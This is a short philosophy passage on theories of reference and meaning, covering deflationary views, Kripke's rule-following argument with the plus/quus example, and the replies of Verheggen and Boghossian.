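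Deflationary views of reference avoid the question of what links words to things by holding that there is little more to reference than the obvious truth of sentences like "'Feynman' refers to Feynman". This explains why nobody needs a theory to use the word "refers", and why the answer is always yes when a speaker asks in her own language whether "plus" means plus. It does not so easily explain why a word in a language she cannot speak refers to one thing rather than another, or why people looking for someone do better if they believe true sentences containing that person's name.

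Kripke's own proposal on Wittgenstein's behalf also gives up the search for a fact that makes Joan mean plus. It describes instead when people are entitled to *say* that she does, which is roughly when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not too strange. The practice is useful because it helps people avoid a grocer who adds up bills in a quus-like way. But Verheggen objects that comparing Joan with her community leaves open what the community means. On the usual reading of the proposal, statements about meaning serve some purpose other than stating facts. Boghossian and others reply that a sentence with any purpose has conditions for its correct use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "Let's write a fugue!", which states no fact. We would naturally say Glenn uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue. But all his past uses also fit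 a rule that, from some future date, makes it correct only if he plans to write a novel. Something has to make the first rule the right one, and the same is true of the rule for using "Joan means plus".
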